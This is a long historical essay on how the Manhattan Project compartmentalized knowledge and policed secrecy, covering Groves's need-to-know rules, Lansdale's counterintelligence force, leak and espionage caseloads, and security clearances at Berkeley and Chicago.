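# Compartmentalization and Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

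## The bomb project and what it had to hide

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with help from Britain and Canada. From 1942 the US Army Corps of Engineers ran it through the Manhattan District, under General Leslie Groves. In August 1945 American aircraft dropped two of the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many of the project's workers learned only then what they had been making. Groves, and the civilian scientists who ran the work before him, relied on compartmentalization, which meant dividing the project's knowledge so that each person or group held only one part of it. The physics of the bomb and the way the Army spread the work across the country shaped how that knowledge was divided.

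### Fission and the two bombs

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that a uranium nucleus breaks into two roughly equal pieces when a neutron strikes it. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that the break released a great deal of energy, and Frisch named it fission. Fission also releases more neutrons, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's official history. If those neutrons split other nuclei, the result is a chain reaction. If no neutrons are lost and each fission causes two more, eighty rounds add up to about 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions, close to the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

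But some neutrons escape through the surface of the metal, and others are absorbed by nuclei that do not split. In a small lump, these losses are too great and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount of material that keeps the reaction going, and criticality is the state in which enough material is close enough together to sustain a chain reaction. The critical mass depends on shape and density. A sphere needs the least material because it has the least surface for its volume, and compressing the metal reduces the amount further. A bomb has to hold its material in a form that falls short of criticality and then change that form very quickly. If the change is too slow, a stray neutron starts the reaction early and the metal pushes itself apart before much of it has split, which bomb designers call a fizzle.

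A bomb could be made from either uranium-235 or plutonium. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in weight. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain that reaction. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so engineers had to sort them by a difference in weight of about one percent. Plutonium is made in a reactor, which the wartime scientists called a pile. A controlled chain reaction in ordinary uranium supplies neutrons, and some of the uranium-238 captures them and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium without having to sort isotopes.

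The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed a bomb for each material. In the gun design, a short cannon inside the bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, and together they exceed the critical mass. In the implosion design, high explosives squeeze a small sphere of plutonium until it is dense enough to become supercritical. Groves (1945) explained in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the gun would not work with plutonium, because plutonium emits neutrons spontaneously and would fizzle before the pieces had fully come together.

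Implosion was harder to get right but needed far less fissile material. The Hiroshima bomb, a gun-type weapon, held about 60 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent, according to *Consistency Tests for the Declarations of U.S. Fissile-Material Production*. The implosion bomb held about 6 kilograms of plutonium, according to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*. In November 1941, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton could say only that a uranium bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms. The true amount was worth hiding because anyone who knew it could work out how large a plant to build.

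### The sites

The Army put most of the work on three government reservations and left the early research in university laboratories. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) tabulated the costs of the main sites through the end of 1945.

| Site | Work | Run by | What it passed on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab), Chicago | Reactor and plutonium research | Arthur Compton, University of Chicago | Reactor science, to Hanford | Not itemized |
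| K-25, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion | Union Carbide | Partly enriched uranium, to Y-12 | $512 million |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Enrichment by thermal diffusion | H. K. Ferguson (builder) | Partly enriched uranium, to Y-12 | $16 million |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Electromagnetic enrichment | Tennessee Eastman | Bomb-grade uranium, to Los Alamos | $478 million |
| Hanford, Washington State | Plutonium production in reactors | DuPont | Plutonium, to Los Alamos | $390 million |
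| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Bomb design and assembly | J. Robert Oppenheimer | Bombs, to the Army Air Forces | $74 million |

Oak Ridge, officially the Clinton Engineer Works, had several enrichment plants because the project's leaders could not predict which method would succeed. Y-12 sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, where the lighter ones followed a tighter curve. K-25 pumped a uranium gas through many porous barriers, which the lighter molecules passed through slightly more readily. In S-50, a late addition, the lighter isotope gathered near the hot wall of a tall double pipe. By the spring of 1945 the operators were starting to run the plants in series, with Y-12 doing the final enrichment.

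The sites had to exchange ideas as well as metal. Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley developed the equipment for Y-12, and a group at Columbia University worked on the K-25 process. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much material as earlier estimated. Gosling recounts that Lawrence lobbied for a bigger plant and Groves doubled the size of the electromagnetic complex. A construction manager in Tennessee could pour the extra concrete without hearing of Oppenheimer's estimate, but somebody had to know about both the estimate and the construction, and any scheme for dividing up the knowledge had to allow for such people.

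The payroll peaked at 125,310 in the summer of 1944, but many more people than that worked on the project because turnover was high. Construction at Hanford lost a fifth of its workforce in an average month. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimates that about 485,000 people had been on the project by August 1945, and everyone who quit left with whatever they had learned. Spending through the end of 1945 came to $1.89 billion. Gosling gives $2.2 billion by the end of the war, but monthly accounts that the historian Stan Norris posted beneath Wellerstein's article reach that total only in December 1946. By either figure, most of the money went to the plants that made bomb material, which took about 80 percent in Wellerstein's breakdown, compared with 4 percent for Los Alamos.

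### Secrecy before the Army

Uranium research was subject to secrecy rules more than two years before Groves joined the project. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a small Uranium Committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him by letter that extremely powerful bombs might be possible. Over the following months, most American physicists agreed to withhold papers on fission. In June 1940 the committee came under the new National Defense Research Committee, headed by the science administrator Vannevar Bush. Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the Uranium Committee and blocked further publication on uranium.

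His organization also adopted the security practices of the Army and Navy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, its subcommittees had to compartmentalize information strictly, classify all sensitive material and obtain a clearance (official permission to see secret information, granted after a background check) for every employee. Bush kept much the same system when Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) in June 1941 and made him its director. In an interview transcript, Groves and Freed (1963), General Groves credits scientists with establishing the policy of extreme secrecy before he arrived. He had some motive to share the responsibility, but the 1940 regulations support his account.

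Bush kept the group at the top of the program very small. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) names five men who dealt with general policy: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Harvard president James Conant, and Bush himself. In January 1942 Roosevelt had returned an earlier report to Bush with a handwritten note advising him to "keep this in your own safe" (Department of Energy, *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*).

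Bush also saw secrecy as a way to control people. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed some petitions it considered too radical. Bush overrode the refusal. He argued, according to Wellerstein's summary in *Documents from Restricted Data*, that so much speculation about uranium was already in print that the project might do better to take in a doubtful scientist, under a secrecy oath and observation, than to leave him outside and free to talk. Bush thought that if a bomb came to look imminent, it might be wise to do the same with "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject.

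On 9 March 1942 Bush reported that the work was going well, and two days later Roosevelt replied in four sentences (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). He wanted the work done quickly because time was "very much of the essence". He agreed to hand later stages to the War Department on condition that Bush was certain it had made "all adequate provision for absolute secrecy". He did not define the phrase, say from whom the work should be kept secret, or say whether speed or secrecy should take priority if they conflicted. Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that over the next three years the project's leaders came to read the condition as a mandate for unprecedented secrecy, even about the existence of a secret project.

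The Army established the Manhattan District on 13 August 1942 and put Groves in charge of the project on 17 September. On 2 December Enrico Fermi's team at Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and on 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. Oppenheimer's laboratory opened at Los Alamos in spring 1943. The plants ran late, and the first four production units at Y-12 did not operate together until April 1944. On 23 April 1945 Groves told Stimson to expect a test of the implosion bomb in early July and a gun bomb, without a prior test, around 1 August. The implosion test took place in New Mexico on 16 July, the gun bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and an implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki on 9 August.

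### Four kinds of secret

"The secret of the atomic bomb" covered at least four different things, and some were much easier to hide than others.

Concealing the project's existence was unusual and difficult. Oak Ridge covered 59,000 acres and Hanford about 430,000. Gosling says Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of the nation's electric power; Wellerstein, citing Cameron Reed's work on the electricity records, puts it closer to 0.9 percent, still a large share for one site. Officials could not hide construction on that scale from the neighbors, but they could hide that the sites belonged to one project, and a dull name helped. Engineer districts took the names of their regions, and the first headquarters was on Broadway, so the district was named "Manhattan." Groves liked what Wellerstein calls the name's "cryptic banality."

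Most people could know all about the huge plant in Tennessee without knowing what it was for, but physicists could work out its purpose much more easily. Wellerstein points out that physicists around the world were familiar with chain reactions, critical mass and the basics of enrichment well before Hiroshima. Early in 1945, seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the enrichment works in Tennessee, and security officers looked for a leak. According to *Documents from Restricted Data*, the visitors were displeased by the treatment and replied that they had deduced it, as any technical person might.

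A foreign physicist could not deduce the project's methods from theory alone, because the hard problems were in chemistry, metallurgy and plant engineering. The barrier for K-25, for instance, had to resist corrosion and contain millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch, and well into 1944 nobody had made one that was good enough. This kind of knowledge was already divided among separate plants and workshops, which probably made it the easiest kind to compartmentalize. It also remained valuable after Hiroshima, when newspapers reported the project's existence and purpose.

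Finally, the project had to hide the date when a bomb would be ready. Wellerstein (2025) observes in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* that the output of bomb material determined when the bombings could happen. Anyone who had the production figures and knew how much material a bomb required could therefore estimate that date. Officials guarded such papers closely, delivering reports to Roosevelt in person and then returning them to Groves, who kept the only file.

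### From whom, and why

The secrecy was originally aimed at Germany, where chemists had discovered fission and, from 1940, a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. If German leaders learned that the Americans took a bomb seriously, they might hurry their own effort or send spies and saboteurs, so even the project's existence had to be kept secret. In April 1945 Groves told Stimson that Germany no longer seemed able to use an atomic bomb in the war, but the secrecy continued.

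In the same memorandum he saw no prospect of a Japanese bomb. Secrecy toward Japan was meant to preserve surprise, which required hiding the weapon and the date. Groves called surprise "the major purpose of the secrecy" in Groves and Freed, a 1963 interview in which he also defended the choice to bomb without a demonstration. Hindsight may have made surprise seem more important to him, but the National Counterintelligence Center also ranks it as the most important aim from a military standpoint.

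The Soviet Union was an ally, but Groves said he had regarded it almost from the start as a future enemy. He told Freed that the American government had paid for the work and that he had no right to give away something that belonged to the American people. Groves more or less applied this reasoning to every other country. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 did not guarantee even Britain, a partner, any design, construction or operating information. A state with years to build its own bomb would want the methods above all. By 1945 Groves knew that Soviet diplomats and agents had been seeking details of the project since early 1943.

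Secrecy protected the project from Congress as well as from enemies. Congress could stop the project, which Germany probably could not do. The project's leaders feared that members would cut off the money or force a public debate, Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data*, and they told only a handful of members what the money was for. Gosling treats this as a hidden benefit of secrecy, because with White House backing, Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Roosevelt also kept the State Department in the dark, apparently because he thought someone there would talk.

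The project had two reasons to keep its work secret from the public. Foreign governments could read anything American newspapers printed, and citizens curious about a giant building site wrote to their members of Congress.

Groves could not hide the project's existence from its workers, but he hid its purpose from most of them and let each learn only the methods that the job required. He did this in large part because the workforce was so big. The National Counterintelligence Center notes that with so many recruits from so many backgrounds, some spies were likely to get in however good the clearance checks were. Most of the leaks that investigators traced came from carelessness or ignorance, and workers who did not know about the bomb could not reveal it by accident.

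## Need-to-know rules and the force that policed them

The Manhattan District limited each worker's knowledge through two rules for access to classified information. A person had to need the information to do his job, and he could have only the amount "necessary for him to execute his function." A machinist who needed the dimensions of one valve, for instance, was not entitled to the drawing of the whole pump. The regulations, which the National Counterintelligence Center quotes, also required managers to organize employees into small teams for separate phases of the work. Members of one team could not inspect or discuss another team's work. This limited what people could learn by looking around or chatting, which the access rules alone did not do.

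Groves applied the need-to-know policy even to Army officers, executive officials and members of Congress. Nobody was to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position."

After the war, Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security." Each man, he wrote, should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else." He thought this rule gave adequate security and also made the project more efficient by "making our people stick to their knitting." In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, and scientists who looked into other people's problems out of curiosity were wasting its time. His claim about efficiency is harder to accept on his word than his claim about security, because he ran the system and many of the scientists under it thought it slowed them down.

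Someone still had to decide what information each job required. Workers often could not ask for what they needed because they did not know it existed. They could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Written agreements listed what information people at different sites could exchange, and anything else needed permission from the district engineer or Groves.

### Splitting drawings, orders and names

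Bush's OSRD had applied compartmentalization mainly to research groups. The Army extended it to almost everything the project did, including purchasing, where ordinary business papers could reveal a great deal. A full set of blueprints would show an engineer what a plant was for, so the District split up the drawings and gave each person as little of the whole as it could. Equipment manufacturers had to make an item in one place and assemble it in another. When the plants were ready to start up, their managers divided the orders for raw materials among several chemical suppliers. Each supplier saw an order for something it already sold, but not the total, which might have hinted at the process.

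Wartime production controls probably made it easier for the District to order supplies without revealing their purpose. *Priorities Program*, written by the District's own historians, explains that the War Production Board, set up in January 1942, ranked programs by urgency and made producers fill orders by that ranking. A supplier therefore had a reason to put a District order first even without knowing what it was for.

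The District also monitored its suppliers' paperwork. Its staff advised on the classification of thousands of contracts, and its inspectors visited firms to check how they stored documents. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, security officers also examined the stock registration statements that contractors filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because these had to describe the company's business to investors. When a contract ended, the firm had to return its classified material or show that it could protect it.

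Security staff assigned code names to sites, materials, equipment and the better-known scientists. Los Alamos was Site Y, and the implosion bomb was Fat Man. Arthur Compton became A. H. Comas, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr appears as "Nicholas Baker" in a 1944 security memo reproduced in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Both men kept their initials. Plutonium was called 94, its atomic number, which a physicist would have recognized more easily than a typist.

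Employees wore badges that showed guards where they could go. Each badge carried the employee's picture, job and level of clearance, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). Construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue. Senior scientists wore white, which at Los Alamos admitted them to Oppenheimer's talks on the laboratory's progress. The museum adds that nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, though his staff presumably handled most requests because the workforce was so large.

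Groves preferred to give instructions orally. Anything on paper "became a security hazard," he said in Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*. This habit kept secrets out of the files but also left later investigators with fewer records of who had decided what.

Even some of the people who planned the security did not know what they were protecting. Newton Stapleton worked in the central security office of DuPont, the Hanford contractor, and had clearance to discuss security planning with the District. He told an interviewer for Voices of the Manhattan Project that he knew the project was classified but did not know it concerned an atomic bomb.

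### An order for uranium

Groves's order for the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb involved most of these controls. He described the order to the journalist Stephane Groueff in January 1965 (*General Leslie Groves's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History).

Groves knew how the enriched uranium would be used. He told Kenneth Nichols, the district engineer at Oak Ridge, how much he wanted, plus a little extra in case Oppenheimer decided that the bomb needed more, and asked for all of it at the earliest possible date.

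Nichols gave the scheduling to a group under Peterson. The calculation was difficult because the uranium could take several routes. Some went through thermal diffusion, gaseous diffusion, and then the final electromagnetic stage at Y-12, while some skipped diffusion and went through both electromagnetic stages. The operators could also choose between a small output of highly enriched uranium and a larger output of less enriched material. New units kept starting up, and each one could change the best arrangement overnight. Peterson's group therefore had to know the output and enrichment level of every uranium plant. Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley was originally supposed to do this work. Moving it to the District kept the combined figures among Nichols's staff, although Groves did not give secrecy as the reason.

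The workers at Y-12 saw much less. Project officials had given them a plausible but false account of the process and the product, and they relied on it to run their equipment. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, guards moved material between the sites, often in converted ambulances or other disguised vehicles. A guard had to know the route and the need for care, but not the plant's monthly output.

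At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer knew the delivery date because Groves had built the laboratory's schedule around it. His staff would need about three days to form the metal into its final shapes, and every other part of the gun bomb had to be ready by then. For this work, he did not need to know how Peterson had routed the uranium through Tennessee.

Just before the deadline, the plants could produce some extra material at the expense of later output. Groves estimated that this might bring the first bomb forward by a couple of days and set the second back by perhaps a week. A plant manager who knew only his own production quota could not have judged whether this was worthwhile. Someone who knew the military schedule had to make the choice, and at Oak Ridge the people who carried it out had to know how all the uranium plants worked together.

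Groves was probably the only person who followed the whole project from day to day, from the plants and the bomb design to the intelligence reports. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls him the only person knowledgeable about the entire project, which is too strong if it means that nobody else knew the outline. Bush and Conant had run the program before he did. The physicist Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, reviewed the proposed rules for exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos. In December 1942 Compton suggested adding to the number of "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization," which implies that a few such people already existed.

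In a conversation with Groueff archived by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves said that Roosevelt knew he had the job and assumed he was doing his best. Groves did not tell him about the long failure to make a working barrier for K-25. He found the lack of oversight convenient but thought Roosevelt had made a mistake, and said that nobody in the president's position should have let him "go freewheeling." By his account, the rules that kept workers from seeing beyond their jobs also left him with very little supervision.

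### Lansdale's group

The force that policed these rules grew out of a test of the scientists' discretion. Early in 1942 Conant was worried about loose talk and asked General George Strong, the head of Army intelligence, to lend him an officer. Strong sent John Lansdale, a reserve officer and trial lawyer from Cleveland. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Lansdale* dates the assignment to February, months before the Manhattan District existed. Lansdale went to the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley without saying who he was and, Groves told Groueff, learned a great deal just by hanging around and listening. The project's leaders were horrified when he revealed what he had heard. Bush and Conant later asked Groves to tighten security.

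After the Army took over, Strong gave Lansdale responsibility for counterintelligence, which meant detecting and stopping spies and saboteurs. Lansdale visited the service commands, the Army's regional headquarters within the United States, and asked each to choose an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the local intelligence chief and the commanding general. His own group, which worked from the Pentagon under the cover of the Investigation Review Branch, was formally part of Army intelligence but answered to Groves in practice. The District had a separate, smaller staff under Captains Horace Calvert and Robert McLeod, who set up its Intelligence Section in February 1943. That summer the District merged this section with the office that handled plant and personnel security.

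This arrangement lasted until the War Department decided to transfer domestic counterintelligence to the service commands from 1 January 1944. The National Counterintelligence Center explains the change as an economy measure that would free investigators for work overseas. Groves told Groueff that Eleanor Roosevelt had brought it about to protect people with Communist records, but he was repeating what others had told him and offered no supporting document. His stronger objection was the practical one that, without central files, a man under surveillance in New York could move to Baltimore, where officers would know nothing about him.

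Lansdale failed to get his group exempted. Groves then obtained permission to set up his own organization and chose the investigators he wanted from the Army. The Army formed a special Counter Intelligence Corps detachment for the project on 18 December 1943, according to the U.S. Army's *CIC Detachment Ensures Success of Manhattan Project*. It began with 25 officers and 137 enlisted agents and grew over the next year to 148 officers and 161 enlisted agents. Not counting guards and military police, that is about one officer or agent for every 400 people on the project's payroll at its peak.

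Most of the officers were young lawyers, some of whom had not yet passed the bar. Many of the enlisted agents had been detectives or insurance adjusters. Groves also wanted a few people with unusual connections. One was the son of a senior New York police official, which helped him get cooperation from police departments around the country. Another, Philip Fell, came from a rich family and followed suspects through Manhattan nightclubs, where the headwaiters knew him as a good tipper. He took his wife along without telling her whom he was watching.

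### Parsons's division and the reports to Groves

Groves brought Lansdale into his Washington office as special assistant for security, but Lansdale did not command the detachment. Lieutenant Colonel William Parsons ran the new Intelligence and Security Division at Oak Ridge from February 1944, and by early 1945 it had six branches.

| Branch | Main work |
|---|---|
| Clinton Engineer Works | Guards and military police at Oak Ridge; security offices in the plant areas; review of security cases |
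| Security | Security of manufacturing plants; shipments of secret material and equipment |
| Administration | Personnel security; the division's mail, records and confidential funds |
| Safeguarding Military Information | Security education, censorship and the handling of classified material |
| Branch Offices | Coordination of security work in the eleven field areas |
| Evaluation and Review | Subversion inquiries; field reports; special reports for senior officials |

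The eleven branch offices stretched from New York to Pasadena. A branch officer usually served as the local Army engineer's security officer but took orders from the District's intelligence chief. The branch offices could also use information from the FBI and other agencies. Field teams regularly sent written reports to the Evaluation and Review Branch, which kept them together at Oak Ridge.

In 1943, as suspected espionage cases increased, Groves had some of the District's agents placed undercover in offices, laboratories and plants. They set up listening posts and searched the records of people under suspicion. The District later added permanent surveillance squads, equipped with telephoto lenses and hidden recorders. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes the District's account of their disguises. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than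 two years. Another took a job as a bellhop and was promoted to bell captain within months. According to the U.S. Army, some assignments were so secret that colleagues referred to the agents by code symbols, and only the finance officer who calculated an agent's pay knew exactly where he was.

Agents also guarded the leading scientists, accompanying Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi almost continuously and others when the work called for it. Colonel James Marshall, the first district engineer, suggested that the bodyguards act as drivers, which would disguise their purpose and reduce the risk of car accidents. Compton's guard, a former Chicago policeman, traveled as his special assistant and served on the local police force when Compton was at Oak Ridge.

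On the organization chart, field reports went to Parsons, then Nichols, then Groves. In practice, Parsons kept Groves informed in person, and Lansdale dealt directly with the field from an office beside Groves's. Groves admitted to Groueff that this caused trouble. Lansdale was supposed to advise local officers, but he sometimes gave them orders, occasionally to do things Nichols had forbidden, and Groves eventually had to restrain him. Still, the shortcut gave Groves information that his subordinates could not easily filter. He used it to brief the Military Policy Committee (the small group that supervised him) and the senior officials above it.

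Unlike the rest of the project, the security force collected scattered reports in one place, because a detail from Chicago might make sense only beside a detail from Berkeley. Groves accepted this reasoning much more readily for spy reports than for physics. General Marshall, the Army chief of staff, gave Groves control of foreign atomic intelligence for the same reason, since several agencies were gathering it and an officer who received one fragment might not recognize its importance.

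About three hundred agents could not watch everyone, so the District relied heavily on persuasion. Every worker signed a pledge of silence. The security staff put reminders in pay envelopes, on telephones and in project newspapers, and showed training films. The staff could not explain much about why the secrets mattered without revealing them. The District's historians wrote that the appeal therefore rested largely on "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and the value of surprise, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*.

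### Loose talk and the caseload

Volume 14 of the Manhattan District History has the fullest count of security cases. Groves commissioned this secret history in late 1944 to record what the District had done and how, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. The volume lists more than 1,000 general inquiries into subversion, more than 1,500 cases in which project information reached unauthorized people, about 100 suspected espionage cases, and about 200 suspected sabotage cases.

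Most of the 1,500 leaks seem to have been accidental. According to *A Guide to Manhattan Project* (Kesaris, 1977), an appendix to the volume reproduces newspaper clippings as examples of typical leaks. Investigators could not tell in advance which remarks were harmless, so they tried to trace every one to its source. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which they compared unfavorably with the power of God. Agents traced the seemingly unrelated sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. Physicists had discussed uranium-235 openly before the war, so a preacher did not need a source at Oak Ridge to mention it.

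Other cases involved real indiscretions. From September 1943 the District took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the procedures for handling classified material. According to FAS, an employee who broke the rules usually received a reprimand, a reminder that the Espionage Act might apply, and a warning not to do it again. The treatment was mild, perhaps because the force expected carelessness and wanted people to go back to work.

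These totals show that the District took loose talk seriously and that there was plenty of it, but they are a poor measure of how well the secrecy worked. An estimated 485,000 people passed through the project, so 1,500 leak cases come to about one for every 320 people. This apparently low rate leaves out every conversation that no agent heard about. An increase in cases could mean that more people were talking or that more agents were listening, and the District was hiring both workers and agents. Some cases, like the sermons, involved no leak from the project.

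The espionage figure is even harder to interpret. The District's historians called the 100 or so cases "suspected," while the National Counterintelligence Center describes them as instances of espionage that investigations turned up. The historians believed that quick action had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information" in each case they detected. Aftergood found that judgment on a page the government released in 2014, and points out that it was wrong, because Soviet agents had penetrated the project. The people who compiled the count were reporting on their own organization and could not include spies it had missed.

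Sabotage is easier to assess because it usually breaks something. Groves ordered his staff to report any suspicion of it to him at once, and agents investigated every fire, accident or breakdown without an obvious normal cause. When the first large magnets at Y-12 failed soon after startup, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt bridging the gaps between the silver bands of its coil. They blamed the manufacturer's poor cleanliness.

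Groves feared sabotage enough to let it influence the design of K-25. His engineers warned him that an interruption might take seventy days to put right. He doubted this, but he built a separate power station and ran its cables underground so the plant would not depend on outside lines that a saboteur or lightning could cut. Somebody drove nails into those cables during construction. Tests revealed the damage before it could interrupt the work, and investigators never found the culprit. The National Counterintelligence Center thinks a disgruntled employee was the most likely explanation. Groves told Groueff that the damage was certainly deliberate, but he could not say whether the person was angry with the government, the foreman or the war.

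The District never established that an enemy agent had sabotaged the project. Investigators examined each suspicious breakdown individually, so this finding is more reliable than their confidence about espionage. The enemy did interrupt production once, on 10 March 1945, when a Japanese balloon carrying bombs struck a power line in the Northwest. The surge triggered the safety devices on Hanford's three reactors, which shut down briefly. The bombs did not explode.

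## Security clearances and the case of Oppenheimer

Investigators looked into recruits' pasts before they learned anything secret. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the FBI checked every worker for a criminal record or suspicious connections with Axis sympathizers. This often took several weeks, and agents sometimes contacted relatives or former employers to settle a doubt. But Lansdale (1987), the project's security chief, wrote in *Military Service* that Army agents did all the investigative work for clearances and that his office asked the FBI for whatever it had on file. He set up the system, so his version is probably closer to the truth. Until September 1942 the FBI was nominally responsible for dealing with subversion on the project, but nobody had told the Bureau that the project existed.

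Most people went through only the routine check. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, agents made a second, more thorough check if the first suggested a risk or turned up too little information. They often did so for scientists and technicians who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from Axis-controlled territory. Some people worked under an interim clearance until their checks were finished.

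The investigators recorded their findings on a War Department form that had a space for conclusions. Lansdale had reviewed such reports for Army intelligence before he worked on the bomb, and as a trial lawyer he found many of the conclusions "appalling." Officers had judged people disloyal because of a rumor or the officers' own political leanings. In one case an agent decided that a major from Cincinnati had Nazi sympathies because he had once belonged to a German-American Bund. General George Patton, who was about to sail for North Africa, had the major carry a ship's captain sealed orders to lock the major in the brig for the voyage there and back. Lansdale thought the man innocent and went to see Patton, but could not change his mind. The major had nothing to do with the bomb, but the Army's counterintelligence agents also investigated the project's scientists.

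The FBI's reports caused a different difficulty. A typical one had a poor summary on top of unedited field reports that mixed solid information with hearsay and speculation. The Bureau deliberately made no recommendations, but if its director, J. Edgar Hoover, disliked an agency's failure to act, he sent copies to the next official up, sometimes as high as the White House. An officer who cleared a doubtful person therefore had to sort out the evidence himself and might have to defend his decision to his superiors. This description is Lansdale's and may be harsh, since he admitted to a feeling "bordering on contempt" for the Bureau.

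His own rule was to treat members of the Communist Party, and people clearly in sympathy with it, as security risks. He believed the American party was loyal to the Soviet Union and worked in effect as a branch of its intelligence service. He considered very liberal opinions or membership in a front organization (a group that Communists were thought to steer secretly) a reason to investigate further, but not proof that someone was a risk. He had trouble getting other officers to observe this distinction.

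### Risk against usefulness

Trained scientists were scarce, so when a background check left doubts, the project's leaders weighed the security risk against what the person could contribute. Groves later said that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the bomb: "Speed of accomplishment was paramount."

Bush had gone further in February 1942, when he cleared Arthur Compton, reasoning that a doubtful scientist was safer inside the project than outside it. Compton already knew the physics of fission, so refusing him clearance would have kept little from him. But Bush wrote in the letter reproduced in *Documents from Restricted Data* that the time to treat every physicist who knew the subject this way "has certainly not arrived."

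Bush's reasoning suited early 1942, when the main secret was that a bomb might be possible. It weakened as the project accumulated methods and production figures that an outsider could not have worked out, because a suspect scientist brought inside could now learn much more than he already knew. It also depended on someone watching him. On 28 February, the date of Bush's letter, Lansdale was at the Berkeley faculty club, posing as a Cleveland lawyer with an interest in research. A scientist who worked on isotope separation told him that a pound of uranium-235 could lift every building in San Francisco half a mile. A week earlier, Lansdale had walked through two open gates marked "No Visitors" and found blueprints for the new cyclotron on a bench.

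### The suspects at Berkeley and Chicago

A year later, Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, the counterintelligence chief of the Army's Western Defense Command, was investigating Communists at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. His agents replaced telephone cords with ones that had an extra wire, which let the telephones pick up conversation in the room even when nobody was making a call. Listeners worked around the clock at a switchboard in the basement of a rented house in Oakland.

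A March 1943 recording captured Steve Nelson, a Communist Party leader on the West Coast, talking at his home with Joseph Weinberg, a young physicist on the project. Nelson said he wanted a comrade who was "absolutely trustworthy." By Lansdale's account, Weinberg volunteered, said he was willing to pass information to the Soviet Union because he believed in it, and described the work. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, information from Communists at the laboratory reached the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco.

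The evidence against Weinberg's friends was much weaker. Agents watching Nelson's house followed two men who left it and met two others in the street. A sidewalk photographer took a picture of all four and tried to sell it to them. When they refused, the agents bought it and used it to identify the men. The four physicists usually named in connection with the photograph are Weinberg, Rossi Lomanitz, David Bohm and Max Friedman. Lansdale wrote that all four were Communists, that all soon left the project, and that the Army inducted at least three. He seems to have remembered the outcome as simpler than it was. Lomanitz lost his draft deferment and went into the Army, but Bohm stayed at Berkeley, although security officers would not clear him for Los Alamos. The photograph showed that the men knew each other, but nobody proved that Lomanitz or Bohm had given secrets to anyone.

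By early 1944, a Soviet agent with an engineering background had made contact with several employees of the Met Lab in Chicago. The FBI learned of him that April, after he had sent a good deal of technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. The laboratory dismissed the employees under suspicion. One of them, the chemist Clarence Hiskey, was a reserve officer, and the Army called him up and posted him to northwestern Canada. Security officers then discovered that he had taken highly classified material with him, so the evidence against him went beyond his associations. They had the material removed from his baggage and transferred him to the Pacific, where he would have no chance to pass on what he knew.

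The government did not try any of these men for espionage during the war. Lansdale thought some of them belonged in prison, but a trial would have exposed more secrets than it protected. Drafting them avoided this problem, since the Army could send a private anywhere and keep him under observation. Lansdale had already persuaded the War Department to set up special companies for suspect soldiers, one for Communist sympathizers and one for Nazi sympathizers. The Army eventually sent the first group to fight the Germans and the second to fight the Japanese, and he heard that both did well.

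Dismissal and the draft worked quickly because nobody had to prove anything, but they also gave the suspect no chance to answer. The National Counterintelligence Center describes a 1944 leak at Berkeley in which a key scientist met Soviet consular officials and told them about reactors, some chemical data and the newly arrived British scientists. The laboratory discharged him at once. The details match the case of Martin Kamen, a co-discoverer of carbon-14, who denied giving away any secrets and later won a libel suit over newspaper reports that linked him to spying. The recording in Weinberg's case was very damaging, but in 1953 a jury acquitted him of committing perjury when he denied Communist ties under oath.

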